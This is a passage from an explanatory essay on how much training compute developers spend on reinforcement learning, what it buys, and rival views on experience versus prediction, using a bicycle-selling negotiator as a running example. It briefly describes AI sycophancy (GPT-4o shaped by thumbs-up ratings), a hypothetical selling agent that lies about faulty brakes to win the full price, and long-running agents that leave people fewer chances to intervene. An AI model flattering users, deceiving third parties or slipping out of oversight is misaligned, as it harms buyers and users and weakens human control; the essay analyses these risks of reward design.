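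The calculation assumes that the developer trains exactly once on every token the model generates. If the developer discards half of the attempts before training, the average compute per generated token falls to 5 FLOP per parameter, and it takes about 17.8 trillion tokens to match pretraining. A KL penalty adds compute because the frozen reference model also has to process every attempt. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts that extra pass, which raises the figure to 10 FLOP per parameter and lowers the matching point to 8.9 trillion tokens. All these estimates leave out the compute used to score attempts, whether by running code or a reward model, and the extra attention compute that long rollouts require.

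R1-Zero's RL compute came nowhere near matching its pretraining compute. Even if every attempt had run to the length limit, its 5.3 million attempts would contain only 0.21 trillion tokens. RL, including the reference model's pass, would then account for 2.3% of the combined compute for pretraining and RL. The real share must have been much smaller, since attempts typically ran to hundreds or thousands of tokens. If they averaged 8,000 tokens, it would be about 0.5%. The rise from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME therefore took a tiny fraction of the compute used for pretraining, much as InstructGPT's large change in behaviour took about 1.6%.

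DeepSeek reported an even smaller figure for V3 itself, the assistant it made from the same base model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training (everything after that), or about 0.2% of the total. But during post-training V3 also learned to imitate the reasoning of models in the R1 series, and the total leaves out the RL that had produced those models. A developer can do a lot of RL on one model, train another to imitate its outputs, and truthfully report that the second model needed hardly any RL.

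### From a few per cent to more than half

RL compute grew quickly from this low base. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it had increased RL training compute roughly another tenfold to develop o3, the successor to o1, and that performance was still improving. It gave no starting figure, so RL could have been 5% or 50% of o3's training compute.

In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4 with a bar chart that showed about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Taken at face value, this means an RL share of about half, but the chart had no numbers and did not show what xAI had counted. The absolute amount is even less certain. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that outside estimates of the company's largest training run range from about $10^{26}$ to $10^{27}$ FLOP.

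In December 2025, DeepSeek reported that its post-training budget for DeepSeek-V3.2 exceeded 10% of the cost of pretraining. That is more than 9% of the two combined, compared with 0.2% of the total for V3 a year earlier. Post-training includes some imitation as well as RL.

The highest shares come from Cursor, which makes a programming tool and trains models to work in it. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026) stated that the company had scaled RL 20 times further than for Composer 1, on the same pretrained model, and that post-training compute "even surpasses the amount used to pretrain the base model". Cursor did not name the base model.

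Cursor released Composer 2 in March, and users soon discovered that the company had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI. Cursor's vice president Lee Robinson replied that only about a quarter of the compute in the final model came from the base, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Composer 2.5 starts from the same Kimi model, and Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that additional training and RL made up 85% of its compute.

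| Model | Date | RL share | What the figure covers | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | September 2024 | unknown | chart without numbers on its compute axis | OpenAI |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | under 0.2% | GPU-hours; all post-training over the full training run | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | at most 2.3% | FLOP; RL over pretraining plus RL | calculated from *DeepSeek-R1* |
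| o3 | April 2025 | unknown | ten times more RL compute, with no starting figure | OpenAI |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 50% | bar chart of pretraining and RL, without numbers | xAI |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | roughly 9% or more | all post-training over pretraining plus post-training | DeepSeek |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | over 50% | all post-training, compared with the base model's pretraining | Cursor |
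| Composer 2 | March 2026 | at most about 75% | everything Cursor added to the base, including more pretraining | Robinson, in The Indian Express |
| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | at most 85% | the same | Cursor |

These figures don't form a single trend because they use different units and totals, and cover both programming and general assistants. The best evidence of a rising share is the growth within DeepSeek's own models, where the share rises no higher than around a tenth.

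OpenAI did not publish enough information to calculate RL's share of compute for o1 or o3. Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear to have published no RL share for any of their models, and xAI has published only the bar chart. Denain and Wu (2026) note in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute. A forecast of how the strongest general models will acquire their social skills therefore has to rely on figures from DeepSeek and a maker of programming tools.

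### Borrowed pretraining

Of Cursor's three figures, the one for Composer 1.5 is probably the closest to a true RL share. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor did its first continued pretraining run for Composer 2. If so, most of Composer 1.5's post-training compute presumably went to RL. But the figure is hard to interpret without knowing the base model, because a small model's pretraining compute is much easier to surpass than a large one's.

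Composer 2 was built on a known base model, Kimi K2.5, but only part of its added training was RL. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases. In the first, Kimi K2.5 was trained further on next-token prediction, using a large collection made up mostly of code, and then briefly on imitating solutions to coding tasks. In the second, it was trained with RL on programming tasks. The main text does not break down the compute by phase, so the public figures show only that RL's share was at most about 75%.

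Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters and, by Tramel's figures, was trained on about 30 trillion tokens, including its predecessor's training. If Cursor added three times the compute used to train this base model and spent all of it on RL, the resulting model would have processed nearly 70 trillion rollout tokens, more than 300 times the most that R1-Zero could have used. The true number must be lower, because some of the compute went to continued pretraining.

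It may be a lot lower if Cursor was counting GPU time or money, since RL uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Denain and Wu assume that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed and RL only 5% to 20%. (Their appendix gives a lower range for RL, 1% to 10%.) If pretraining runs at 25% and RL at 10%, a model that spent 75% of its GPU-hours on RL would have spent only about 55% of its FLOP on RL. At the same rates, a model could spend more than half of its GPU-hours on RL but less than half of its FLOP.

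Cursor's shares are high partly because it started from a model that Moonshot had already pretrained and released. A small company that puts all its compute into improving an existing model in one field can easily use more than the original pretraining did. The resulting model still gets its knowledge of English, and of how people talk to each other, mainly from the base model. Composer 2 therefore doesn't show that three-quarters of the compute for a general model in 2026 went to RL.

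Cursor has since begun pretraining its own model. In The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*, one of the company's founders says it is training a model from scratch with 10 to 20 times as much compute as its earlier ones. Cursor could do more RL on this model than on any before it and still report a lower share of compute spent on RL.

### The pause in pretraining

RL's share of compute also rises when developers cut pretraining. If a developer uses 1 unit of compute on RL and 10 on pretraining, the RL share is 9%. If it cuts pretraining to 4 units for the next model and keeps RL at 1, the share rises to 20%.

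Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. In February 2025 the company released GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model that many people found disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication Transformer that OpenAI probably considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, and on that trend GPT-5 would have used about $10^{27}$ FLOP in pretraining. But when GPT-5 came out that summer, Epoch estimated that OpenAI had used less pretraining compute on it than on GPT-4.5.

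Transformer gives two reasons. The first is a shortage of chips. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and a run of $10^{27}$ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for about three months. Customers were using many of those chips, and OpenAI needed others for experiments. The second reason is that training existing models to reason gave comparable improvements for a tiny fraction of the cost. That fits DeepSeek's experience, since R1-Zero's improvement cost at most a few per cent as much as pretraining its base model. Neither reason is the shortage of human text that Sutskever had warned about.

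Scaling up RL becomes more expensive as its share of a training run grows. When RL is 1% of the run, doing ten times as much raises the total cost by only 9%. When RL is half of the run, doing ten times as much makes the total cost 5.5 times as large. According to Transformer, Epoch's researchers thought in 2025 that post-training could not keep growing at its rate at the time for much more than a year. The philosopher Toby Ord also argues that the later gains from RL take far more compute than the early ones. Both points suggest that RL's share will rise more slowly after it reaches about half, and could fall when developers have the chips for larger pretraining runs. Josh You of Epoch did not expect a pretraining run of $10^{27}$ FLOP before 2027.

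### Compute outside the final run

The shares so far describe the training run that produced a released model. Companies spend most of their research compute on other things, such as small-scale experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. Denain and Wu estimated the fraction that goes to final runs at three companies. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch estimate. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, they compared published models with the spending that both firms disclosed when they went public in January 2026.

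| Company | Research compute | Final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to autumn 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The estimates are rough. MiniMax's figure falls to about 12% without its Hailuo video models, for which Denain and Wu had to guess the training compute. The estimates also measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments tend to waste more GPU time than final runs, so the final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher. Still, all three companies spent most of their research money on work other than the final runs.

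This makes it nearly impossible to infer a company's overall commitment to RL from a single model. If RL took half the compute in a final run at a company like OpenAI, it would account for about 5% of research spending. The 90% spent outside final runs might include hardly any RL or a great deal of it. Experiments include testing reward schemes and running RL on models that the company never releases. An unreleased model's successful attempts may reach customers only as synthetic data used to train the next model. DeepSeek, for example, trained R1 partly on about 600,000 examples that an earlier version of the model had generated after its first round of RL, keeping only the correct ones.

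Chetan Rane, head of product for agents at Scale AI, said in February 2026 that more than half of the company's training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Scale supplies training data to developers including Google DeepMind and Meta, and *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) treats its figure as a sign that AI training in general is moving toward RL. But Rane was counting Scale's own contracts, not compute. Developers can collect web pages for pretraining without hiring Scale, but they may well hire someone to build a practice version of a banking website for RL. The figure is good evidence that developers' demand for RL tasks grew fast, but almost no evidence of how they divide their compute.

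The tasks themselves matter more for social skill. A copy of a banking website can teach a model to find the right form, and Composer's tasks mostly reward working code. In one type of task, Cursor has an agent delete a feature from a program, then asks the model to rebuild it and checks the result with the program's existing tests. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. These tasks don't require the model to work out what others believe or want, except when it must understand a vague request.

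Cursor does use some rewards that involve people. It rewards Composer for how it communicates as well as for its code. It also runs RL with rewards from real users' interactions with the model, and ships an updated version several times a day. These users can respond to the model, unlike the people in a pretraining transcript, but they are mostly deciding whether to keep an edit to their code, so the model learns about only a narrow part of how people behave.

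## 2025 to 2026: what more reinforcement learning buys

In October 2025 Toby Ord published two essays arguing that developers' growing spending on RL would soon stop being good value. The first is about how little a model learns from each attempt, and the second is about how much compute each improvement takes.

### One bit per attempt

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord's first argument is based on how many bits of information a model can learn from each token of pretraining. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much per token. This falls to about 11 bits once the model knows how common each token is. Ord estimates about 3 bits for most of pretraining, when the model can also use the preceding text to predict the next token.

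In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the most a model can learn from one attempt is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, where $p$ is its chance of passing. That is 1 bit when $p$ is one half, and only 0.08 when the model passes 1% or 99% of the time. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each AIME problem, so its reward carried at most one bit per 12,000 tokens, and pretraining supplied about 36,000 times as much per token. Longer tasks widen the gap. Ord guesses that software tasks that take people an hour or two can need a million tokens of output, which would make it about 3 million to one.

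Ord qualifies these upper limits. A model may not absorb everything that pretraining offers, graded rewards can carry more than one bit, and knowing whether an answer was right is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. DeepSeek-R1-Zero illustrates the last point. Its 5.3 million attempts could have given it at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes, of information about which answers were correct, yet that was enough for its large gains in maths.

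Ord's best guess is that learning from so little information makes RL's gains narrow. RL can make a system far better than people at one task, but DeepMind found that training its Atari agents on one game usually impeded learning another. He therefore expects RL to produce fewer of the unexpected abilities that came with each larger pretrained model. The stages of DeepSeek-R1's training fit this, since RL on reasoning improved its maths much more than its replies to users. If he is right, RL on code will do little to improve a model's bargaining, and developers who want social skill from RL will have to train for it directly.

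Haggling suits RL quite well by Ord's measure. Suppose the bicycle can sell at any multiple of $10 from $140 to $200, or not at all. If those eight outcomes are equally likely, the result carries 3 bits of information, and a short chat might take 200 tokens. That is about 180 times as much information per token as R1 got from an AIME problem. The advantage shrinks if the seller reasons for thousands of tokens before each message, and the calculation ignores the compute needed to play the buyer.

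### Ten thousand times the compute

Ord's second essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, compares two charts from OpenAI's announcement of o1. One plots the model's AIME score against RL compute, and the other plots it against inference compute, which the model uses when it answers. Both compute axes are logarithmic and, though unnumbered, appear to cover a hundredfold increase. Over that range, the score rose from about 33% to 66% with more RL compute and from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute.

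The RL line is therefore about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take roughly twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Ord rounds this to 10,000 times as much RL compute, compared with 100 times as much inference compute. The slope of the o1 chart gives about 4,300 times. A later chart, which adds o3, shows a similar score rising from 26% to 88% with 10,000 times as much RL compute, and its slope gives about 7,400 times for a rise from 20% to 80%. The rounding makes RL look a little worse than it is, but hardly changes the argument.

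Ord also argues that much of the benefit of RL is the ability to use inference well. In one comparison of a base model with the reasoning model made from it, RL gave some improvement at a fixed length of reasoning, but it helped much more by letting the model make use of reasoning about 30 times longer. A developer pays for RL once, while the longer reasoning adds to the cost every time somebody uses the model.

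The low information per attempt doesn't explain the shallow slope by itself. If every attempt carried the same small amount, RL would need a fixed multiple of the compute, which would shift the line to the right on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. RL must also become less efficient as training continues. One possible reason is that attempts get longer, as R1-Zero's did. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. That alone would halve the slope, though a developer could partly avoid this by limiting the length of attempts.

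The evidence for the 10,000-to-100 rule is narrow, since the training curves come from one company and one kind of maths test. Ord points out that o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on two other benchmarks, which the rule predicts if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3. But OpenAI has not said how much RL GPT-5 had, so this can't confirm the rule. Extra inference also can't always replace training. Ord notes that some models stop improving with more inference before they reach 80%. Similarly, a weak negotiator given an hour to think may still misjudge the buyer.

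Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that data on RL scaling is thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast. The falling cost answers the worry that RL makes models permanently expensive to use, but it matters less for a developer's newest model, which has to use today's chips and methods.

### The price of the next tenfold

RL looked cheap because it started so small. If a developer spends $r$ times as much on RL as on pretraining and then increases RL tenfold, its total training cost is multiplied by

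$$\frac{1 + 10r}{1 + r}$$

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Effect of ten times more RL on total training cost |
|---|---|
| 1% | × 1.09 |
| 10% | × 1.8 |
| 100% | × 5.5 |
| 1,000% | × 9.2 |

By Ord's rule, each row represents about the same improvement as tripling the model's reasoning tokens. He estimated that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold by October 2025 while at most doubling total training cost. If RL and pretraining used equal compute, another millionfold increase in RL compute would multiply the total cost by about 500,000.

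That number matters to Ord because he thinks matching one step in the GPT series would take a millionfold increase in RL. Each step used about 100 times more pretraining compute, which he thinks is worth about 1,000 times more inference, and he squares that to get a million for RL. Squaring magnifies any error in the inference estimate. If 100 times more pretraining were worth only 300 times more inference, the RL figure would fall to 90,000. That is still unaffordable, so his conclusion would hold, but a large improvement in how developers do RL would overturn it.

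He forecast that RL could grow about tenfold more, perhaps with another jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, and that this would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". The compute figures since then are mixed. At roughly the level that DeepSeek reported for V3.2, another tenfold increase in RL would not quite have doubled the total cost, so DeepSeek could still scale RL cheaply. Cursor kept adding training compute after it had exceeded the compute used for pretraining, which suggests that developers will pay the higher cost when they care about one field.

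The strongest general models would be a better test, but their developers haven't published the numbers. Models improved a great deal in the following year, but that doesn't refute Ord. Better pretraining, longer reasoning and better RL methods could all have contributed, and he expected the gains to come increasingly from longer reasoning.

### Where the curve flattens

Ord treats his straight lines as the middle of a longer S-shaped curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured the rest of the curve. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters, and their largest run took 100,000. R1-Zero's RL took about as many, on older chips. They fitted the model's average pass rate on maths problems, $R_C$, as a function of RL compute $C$:

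$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the pass rate before RL, $A$ is the ceiling it approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the pass rate rises. With $B = 2$, close to the value in one of their experiments, a model reaches 90% of its eventual gain at three times $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 99% at ten times. Another tenfold increase in compute would add less than 1% of the gain, far less than a straight-line extrapolation would give.

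The curve is useful for forecasting. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run, and the second 50,000 followed it closely. Their recipe, ScaleRL, combines existing methods and has an estimated ceiling of 0.61, higher than those of the recipes they compared it with, including DeepSeek's.

Several choices raised the ceiling. In an early version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. A different loss function also helped, as did larger batches of problems and longer attempts, although the last two slowed early progress. Other choices, such as how to normalise the advantages, mainly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling. But when Khatri and colleagues removed one component at a time from the finished recipe, the ceiling usually stayed about the same, even without the more precise arithmetic.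 This suggests that the ceiling depends on the whole recipe, and that different components can prevent the same problem.

Meta's larger Llama 4 Scout had a much higher performance ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model, and surpassed it with a sixth of the RL compute. Better pretraining can therefore greatly reduce the amount of RL needed.

All of these ceilings apply to a fixed model and a fixed set of about 53,000 problems. More compute meant going through the same problems again, so some of the flattening may come from running out of useful problems. The curve does not apply to a developer who keeps writing new problems. The supply of problems for training social skill could be large, since every new buyer is a new problem as long as the buyers differ from one another.

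### A joint law from chess

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, from July 2026, varies the amount of both pretraining and RL, whereas Khatri and colleagues did not vary how long they pretrained their models. It uses chess because small models can play it and a program can check every move. The researchers pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from the website Lichess, using next-token prediction. They then trained the models on examples of reasoning, which list possible continuations in chess notation and end with the best one. Finally, they applied RL on puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was right. The main analysis covers 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, at four model sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters.

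The share of puzzles a model solves in one try follows

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

$L$ is the model's pretraining loss on human games, $N$ its number of parameters, $T$ its number of pretraining tokens and $C_{\text{RL}}$ its RL compute. $f$ is the score at $C_{\text{ref}} = 10^{20}$ FLOP of RL, and $g$ is the gain from each further tenfold increase in RL. Both depend on pretraining. With the published constants, lowering the loss from 0.50 to 0.45 raises $f$ from 24% to 43% on the medium-hard puzzles, and ten times as many pretraining tokens raises $g$ by about 1.7 percentage points. So a model that learned to predict human moves better in pretraining scores higher at the reference amount of RL and gains more from further RL, even though RL never rewards it for predicting a human move.

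The researchers used this law to find the best way to divide a budget. The optimal RL share rose from about 20% for the 50-million-parameter model to 28% for the 680-million-parameter model, each at the smallest budget at which that size was the best choice. A developer who misses the best split by a few percentage points loses little.

This law is unreliable for models much larger than those in the search. It is a straight-line approximation to an S-curve like ScaleRL's, valid only where the curve is still climbing. With enough compute, it would predict that a model solves more than 100% of the puzzles. The largest budget in the search was $10^{21}$ FLOP, and DeepSeek-V3-Base took over 3,000 times as much for pretraining alone. When the researchers hid the 680-million-parameter runs and predicted them from the smaller ones, the typical error was about three times as large as for any other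 size. The share rises by about 7 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, so extending the law to a trillion parameters gives about 50%. That is roughly what xAI's chart showed for Grok 4, but the match is a coincidence.

Chess also differs from language in ways that affect the split. It has a vocabulary of 81 tokens, exact answers and no need for general knowledge. Extra pretraining data lowers the loss much faster in chess, with an exponent of 0.68 compared with about 0.28 for language. The researchers warn against reading their numbers as predictions for language models. Longer pretraining also led to faster gains from RL in a 1-billion-parameter language model that they trained on maths, and this general pattern is the finding most likely to carry over.

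The optimal share also depends on how many tries the model gets. All these figures are for solving a puzzle in one try. When a model needed only one success in 16 tries, RL often added almost nothing to the larger models, and more pretraining was the better use of compute.

### New abilities or better aim

That difference is central to a dispute about what RL does. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured it with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and after RL it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never.

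| | One try | 128 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 99.9% |
| After RL | 45% | 50% |

RL has made the model nine times as good on a first try while halving the range of problems it can solve.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern across maths, code and questions about images. They mostly used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, comparing each starting model with a version that other researchers had trained further by RL. The RL-trained models won at $k = 1$, in one case by nearly 30%, but the starting models overtook them as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds. On a set of maths problems called Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9% at $k = 128$. The base models also already gave a reasonable probability to the solutions that the RL-trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what current RL can achieve.

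Lucky guesses can't explain much of this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 grade-school problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. In code, a program that passes every test is very unlikely to be a guess. But a model that solves a problem once in 128 tries is of little use to someone who can't tell which try was right. For that person, RL has supplied the ability to solve the problem, even if the base model could have solved it given enough tries.

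Other researchers reached different conclusions, which the chess study summarises. Yuan and colleagues argued in 2025 that RL can combine skills from pretraining into new ones. Sun and colleagues found sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others. Khatri and colleagues cite ProRL, a project that trained a small model for 16,000 GPU-hours and reported strategies beyond those of its base. The question was still open in June 2026, when a paper replied to Yue and colleagues in its title, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). Yue and colleagues had allowed for such results by limiting their claim to current methods and suggesting longer training, better exploration and interaction over many turns.

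Chess lets researchers compute the probability a model gives each legal move before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% into the model's top three choices. It also sometimes raised the probability of a wrong favourite while the correct move stayed out of the top three. Both effects became more common as the puzzles got harder, which helps explain why RL raised first-try scores without reliably raising the score for 16 tries.

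This shows that RL does more than exaggerate a model's existing preferences. It is weaker evidence that RL goes beyond the earlier model's range, because 5% is a generous definition of "nearly absent". A model that gives a move a 4% chance on each try has a 48% chance of playing it at least once in 16 tries, and a 99.5% chance in 128. By Yue and colleagues' measure, the model could already find that move.

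### What this means for a seller

If RL mostly selects among things a model can already do, imitation still sets the range of its social skills. A base model that has read millions of human exchanges can play a seller who is patient, who flatters, who bluffs, or who volunteers that the brakes need work. RL that rewards a higher sale price would make the most lucrative of these approaches the usual one, but it could hardly reward a tactic the model never tried.

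The negotiators that Lewis and colleagues trained are a small example, since RL brought out a bluff that imitation alone had made unlikely. The bluff seems similar to the rare correct moves in chess. The networks used ordinary sentences, but RL changed when they used them. A seller could likewise combine familiar tactics into a plan that nobody has written down. The plan would be new in practice, even if a person might have written each message.

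People also don't give each other 128 tries. An insulted buyer won't usually let the seller start again, so the first-try score matters more in social life than in maths. RL could therefore make a large difference to how well models deal with people, even if it adds little to what they can do given many tries. Some of that benefit may come from training on unrelated tasks such as maths. GPT-4.1 played the inspection game about as well as people once it had to predict its opponent's move before acting, and RL on maths teaches models to reason before they answer. A model with that habit may more often use what it already knows about people.

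But a narrower range of replies could be a serious loss in conversation. A maths problem has one right answer, so a model can safely forget the wrong ways to solve it, but a reply that suits one buyer may offend the next. If RL has trained a seller to rely on one successful manner, it will have less to fall back on. RL may also make a model more confident in its mistakes, such as its misreading of an unusual buyer.

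These are inferences from maths, code and chess, where the pass@k experiments took place. The division of compute would also differ in social RL. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, trained small models on maths under fixed budgets. With rewards from simple rules, the best runs spent about 72% of their compute on updating the model. With a second model as judge, this fell to about 44%, partly because running the judge used some of the budget. A model that learns to haggle needs someone to play the buyer, and often a judge as well, so the same RL budget would leave less compute for learning.

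Training can widen a model's range. AlphaGo Zero found new strategies without any human moves to learn from, though it had exact rules and an opponent that improved with it. Yue and colleagues found that a model's range also widens when it is trained on a stronger model's answers, which is still imitation but doesn't require a human example.

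## 2025 to 2026: rival bets on experience and on better prediction

David Silver, one of the main designers of AlphaGo Zero, thinks the strongest AI systems will learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks surprising new abilities still come mainly from better prediction. If Silver is right, future systems will learn about people by interacting with them or with simulations of them. On Pachocki's view, most of that understanding will still come from the base model, and RL will bring it out.

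### The case for experience

Silver set out his argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), written with Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found modern reinforcement learning. They accept that imitation can make a system competent at many things, but doubt that it can make one superhuman at the most important ones. In maths, coding and science, they say, developers have already used most of the data that could improve a strong system, or soon will. Discoveries that nobody has made yet aren't in the data, and any fixed method of producing synthetic data soon falls behind the model that learns from it. That leaves the system's own interaction with the world, which can produce better data as the system improves.

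Their best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with software that checks proofs. So experience can produce a thousand times as much data as people supplied, but AlphaProof still needed the human proofs to get started, and it had a reliable checker of a kind that doesn't exist for social life.

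Silver and Sutton also want agents to learn over months or years instead of in short episodes. A language tutor could follow one student for a year and find out which explanations the student remembered. This would also help with social skill, because a seller who deals with the same customers for years learns how a broken promise affects later sales, while a seller trained on single sales doesn't.

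### Rewards from consequences

In RLHF, raters judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement and think it limits the model, because a better strategy gets no reward if the raters don't recognise it. They would rather use "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens afterwards. A health assistant's reward might combine resting heart rate, sleep and exercise. People can also supply grounded rewards, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it was good. An expert who approves the recipe without tasting the cake is prejudging it. For the bicycle seller, a grounded reward would be the money received, with a deduction if the buyer returns the bike.

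One signal such as profit would make a poor goal for a general assistant. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a scheme in which a second network builds the reward out of the available signals to suit the user's request, and the user's feedback corrects that network. In symbols, the developer looks for

$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[F(\pi_\phi)\big], \qquad \pi_\phi = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_\phi(h_t)\Big]$$

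Here $h_t$ is the record of the agent's interactions with the user and the world up to time $t$, $r_\phi$ is the reward that the second network computes from it, and $\pi_\phi$ is the agent trained to maximise that reward. $F$ is the user's feedback on the agent. A little human feedback can then guide a lot of learning from other signals.

But $F$ still measures whether the user is pleased. OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings also came from users rating answers they had received, and they may have helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues' participants likewise rated responses they had received, and they gave higher ratings to the model that left them less willing to repair a relationship. A better signal would be whether the two friends were on speaking terms three months later, but a developer can rarely observe that.

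Haggling has a further problem, because the buyer isn't the user. An agent that lies about the brakes may get the full price and please the seller, and this scheme penalises the lie only if the buyer's complaint affects the agent's reward. Silver and Sutton say that an agent could notice when it was causing people concern or distress and change its behaviour. That would help if its reward counted the buyer's distress. They also concede that agents acting on their own for long periods would give people fewer chances to intervene.

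Real consequences take time, too. Silver and Sutton mention that this could slow AI self-improvement, since drug trials, for example, take a long time. It would also slow AI systems' learning of social skills. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts at its problems, and an AI seller that needed as many attempts to learn from real buyers would have to go through 5.3 million negotiations.

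### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence through RL. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest seed investment ever. Sequoia Capital, an investor, describes the plan in its announcement *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "No pre-training. No imitation", with an agent learning "in a world built to teach it".

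This goes further than AlphaProof did, and further than AlphaStar, which Silver worked on with three of the company's new cofounders. AlphaStar did badly in its short training runs without human games. $1.1 billion can pay for much longer runs, but more training wouldn't solve the problem of the two drivers. An agent whose world contains other agents but no people may learn conventions that no person follows.

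An agent that learns from experience could learn human conventions afterwards by meeting people. Silver and Sutton point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, which includes people. Dogs learn to live with people very well, but breeders spent thousands of years making them suited to it. An agent without that preparation would have to learn everything from slow and expensive contact with real people, including much that a base model gets from text.

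Ineffable appears to have published no results. FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* gives a median forecast of early 2028 for the first result and predicts that it will come from games or simulated environments. Like AlphaZero's results, such a result could be impressive without showing much about social skill.

Sutton has founded a company, Oak Lab in Toronto, with his former student Khurram Javed. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, they want to build an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. The founders have described their aims and older ideas, but Oak Lab too appears to have published no results.

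In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". They base this on what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complicated than any agent or simulator. If so, an agent can learn only an approximation, which it has to keep correcting as it encounters more of the world. Text from a model can't correct that approximation because the model is an approximation too.

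This is also an objection to Ineffable's plan, since an artificial world is much simpler than the real one. The simplification may not matter for maths or Go, but it probably does for social skill, because a simulated buyer has only the motives and moods that its designers or its training gave it. Yet Sutton's alternative of learning from the world itself is limited by the shortage of time and willing buyers.

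The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab* reports that Sutton also criticizes generative AI as a whole. He thinks it imitates well but can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own outputs. OpenAI's recent results in mathematics are hard to reconcile with this view, unless they are due to the RL that followed the imitation training.

### The case for prediction

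Pachocki gives most of the credit to prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, he describes pretraining as the stage that creates a model's abilities, and prompting, fine-tuning and RL as ways to "elicit" those latent abilities. His evidence is the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of held-out data.

Log-perplexity is the pretraining loss averaged over tokens, so a model that gave every correct token a probability of 37% would score 0.99. The third column below converts each score to the equivalent probability.

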